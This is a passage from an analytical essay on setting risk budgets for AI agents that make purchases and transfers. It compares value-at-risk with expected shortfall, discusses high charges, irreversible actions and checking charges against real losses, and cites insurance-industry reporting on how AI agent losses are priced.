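A ledger based on value-at-risk would count each of these contracts as zero risk, so the agent could sign any number of them. After 20, the chance of at least one loss is about 56%. A ledger based on expected shortfall avoids this problem, because the expected shortfall of the total loss never exceeds the sum of the contracts' individual expected shortfalls, however the losses depend on each other. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge the difference and say their design would work with either measure.

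Value-at-risk also ignores how bad the worst cases are. When Nagaraj and Lee ran a simulation without safeguards, the value-at-risk at the 99% level was about $17,000, but the expected shortfall was about $166,000 because a few irreversible transfers caused very large losses. As they added safeguards, value-at-risk fell below the company's limit of $2,500, but expected shortfall stayed above it.

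However, using expected shortfall would not have prevented the failures under the shared trigger. Calculated from the simulation's ordinary losses, it is about 60% of an order's value, below the 75% that the average order lost once recoveries fell.

### Charges that fail safely

Supporters of budgets can accept most of these objections and still argue for high charges. People complain when a charge is too high because agents stop working, but nobody notices one that is too low until the money is gone. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring on the high side. Their rule applies the highest matching charge to unidentified actions, but it doesn't help with misidentified ones, such as the final transfers that were mistaken for refundable ones.

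For purchases, a company could charge the full price of every order against its risk budget. An order cannot lose more than its price, so total losses would stay within $250,000 even if the company recovered nothing. In a simulation with both refundable and final purchases, charges based on expected recovery allowed 1.8 times as much purchase value as a cap based on full prices. A company worried about shared triggers might reasonably give up that extra value. However, this approach requires a known maximum loss, so it would not work for a leaked contract, which has no price that limits the damage.

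Some actions are too risky to budget for, even when their risk is measured correctly. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of review or recovery can replace making an irreversible disaster impossible in advance. Their proof assumes that review cannot stop such an action, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Their calculation about volume is more persuasive. In one simulation, review still left a 0.066% chance of disaster per session, or about 660 disasters in a million sessions. At that rate, a 1% risk budget would cover only 15 sessions. A company in this position should remove the permission, as a fixed scope would, rather than budget for its use.

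### Checking charges against real losses

The disagreement would be much narrower if companies compared charges with what their agents later lost. The software would record each charge before the action, and the company would record the loss after any recovery. If the charges were 95th percentiles, losses should exceed them in about 50 of 1,000 purchases. If losses exceeded them in 120, the charges would be too low. If losses exceeded them in 50 but almost all of those fell in one week, the charges would be right on average but too low that week.

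The comparison should also cover each role separately, as well as the cases an orchestrator selected. It would miss the actions that the budget blocked, since nobody can observe the harm they would have caused.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) say that there are no completed insurance claims for AI agents yet. They estimated losses from an agent's recorded actions and the customer's circumstances, using public incidents to set the dollar amounts. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 of their labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this did not confirm the size of the losses. On 5,000 records of coding agents, their risk score ranked the more dangerous of two runs higher about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence that software can rank risks, but it does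 not show that software can estimate losses in dollars.

Insurers also find AI risks hard to price because they have relatively little claims history for losses caused by AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals reported that clients had already suffered AI-related losses. The survey covers AI in general and doesn't show whether anyone had estimated those losses correctly beforehand.

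Correlated losses worry insurers too. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports an Aon executive's view that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and partly a way to sell new insurance products.

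A single company is unlikely to collect enough evidence about rare harms. To show with 95% confidence that a payment goes wrong less than 0.02% of the time, it would need about 15,000 payments without an error. At the 30 payments a month that the purchasing system's budget covers, this would take more than 40 years.

Companies would therefore have to pool their records. The think tank CSIS, in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety. The database would also need to record how many actions caused no harm if it were used to set charges, because a rate can't be calculated from incidents alone.

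Even a good database may go out of date quickly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) also call for shared incident data, along with models of catastrophic losses, but they expect traditional actuarial methods to struggle with a technology that changes this fast. (The corresponding author works for a company that underwrites AI risks.) A company that replaces the model behind its payments agent would have to find out how far the old error rate still applies, and until then it should deduct more from the agent's risk budget for each payment.
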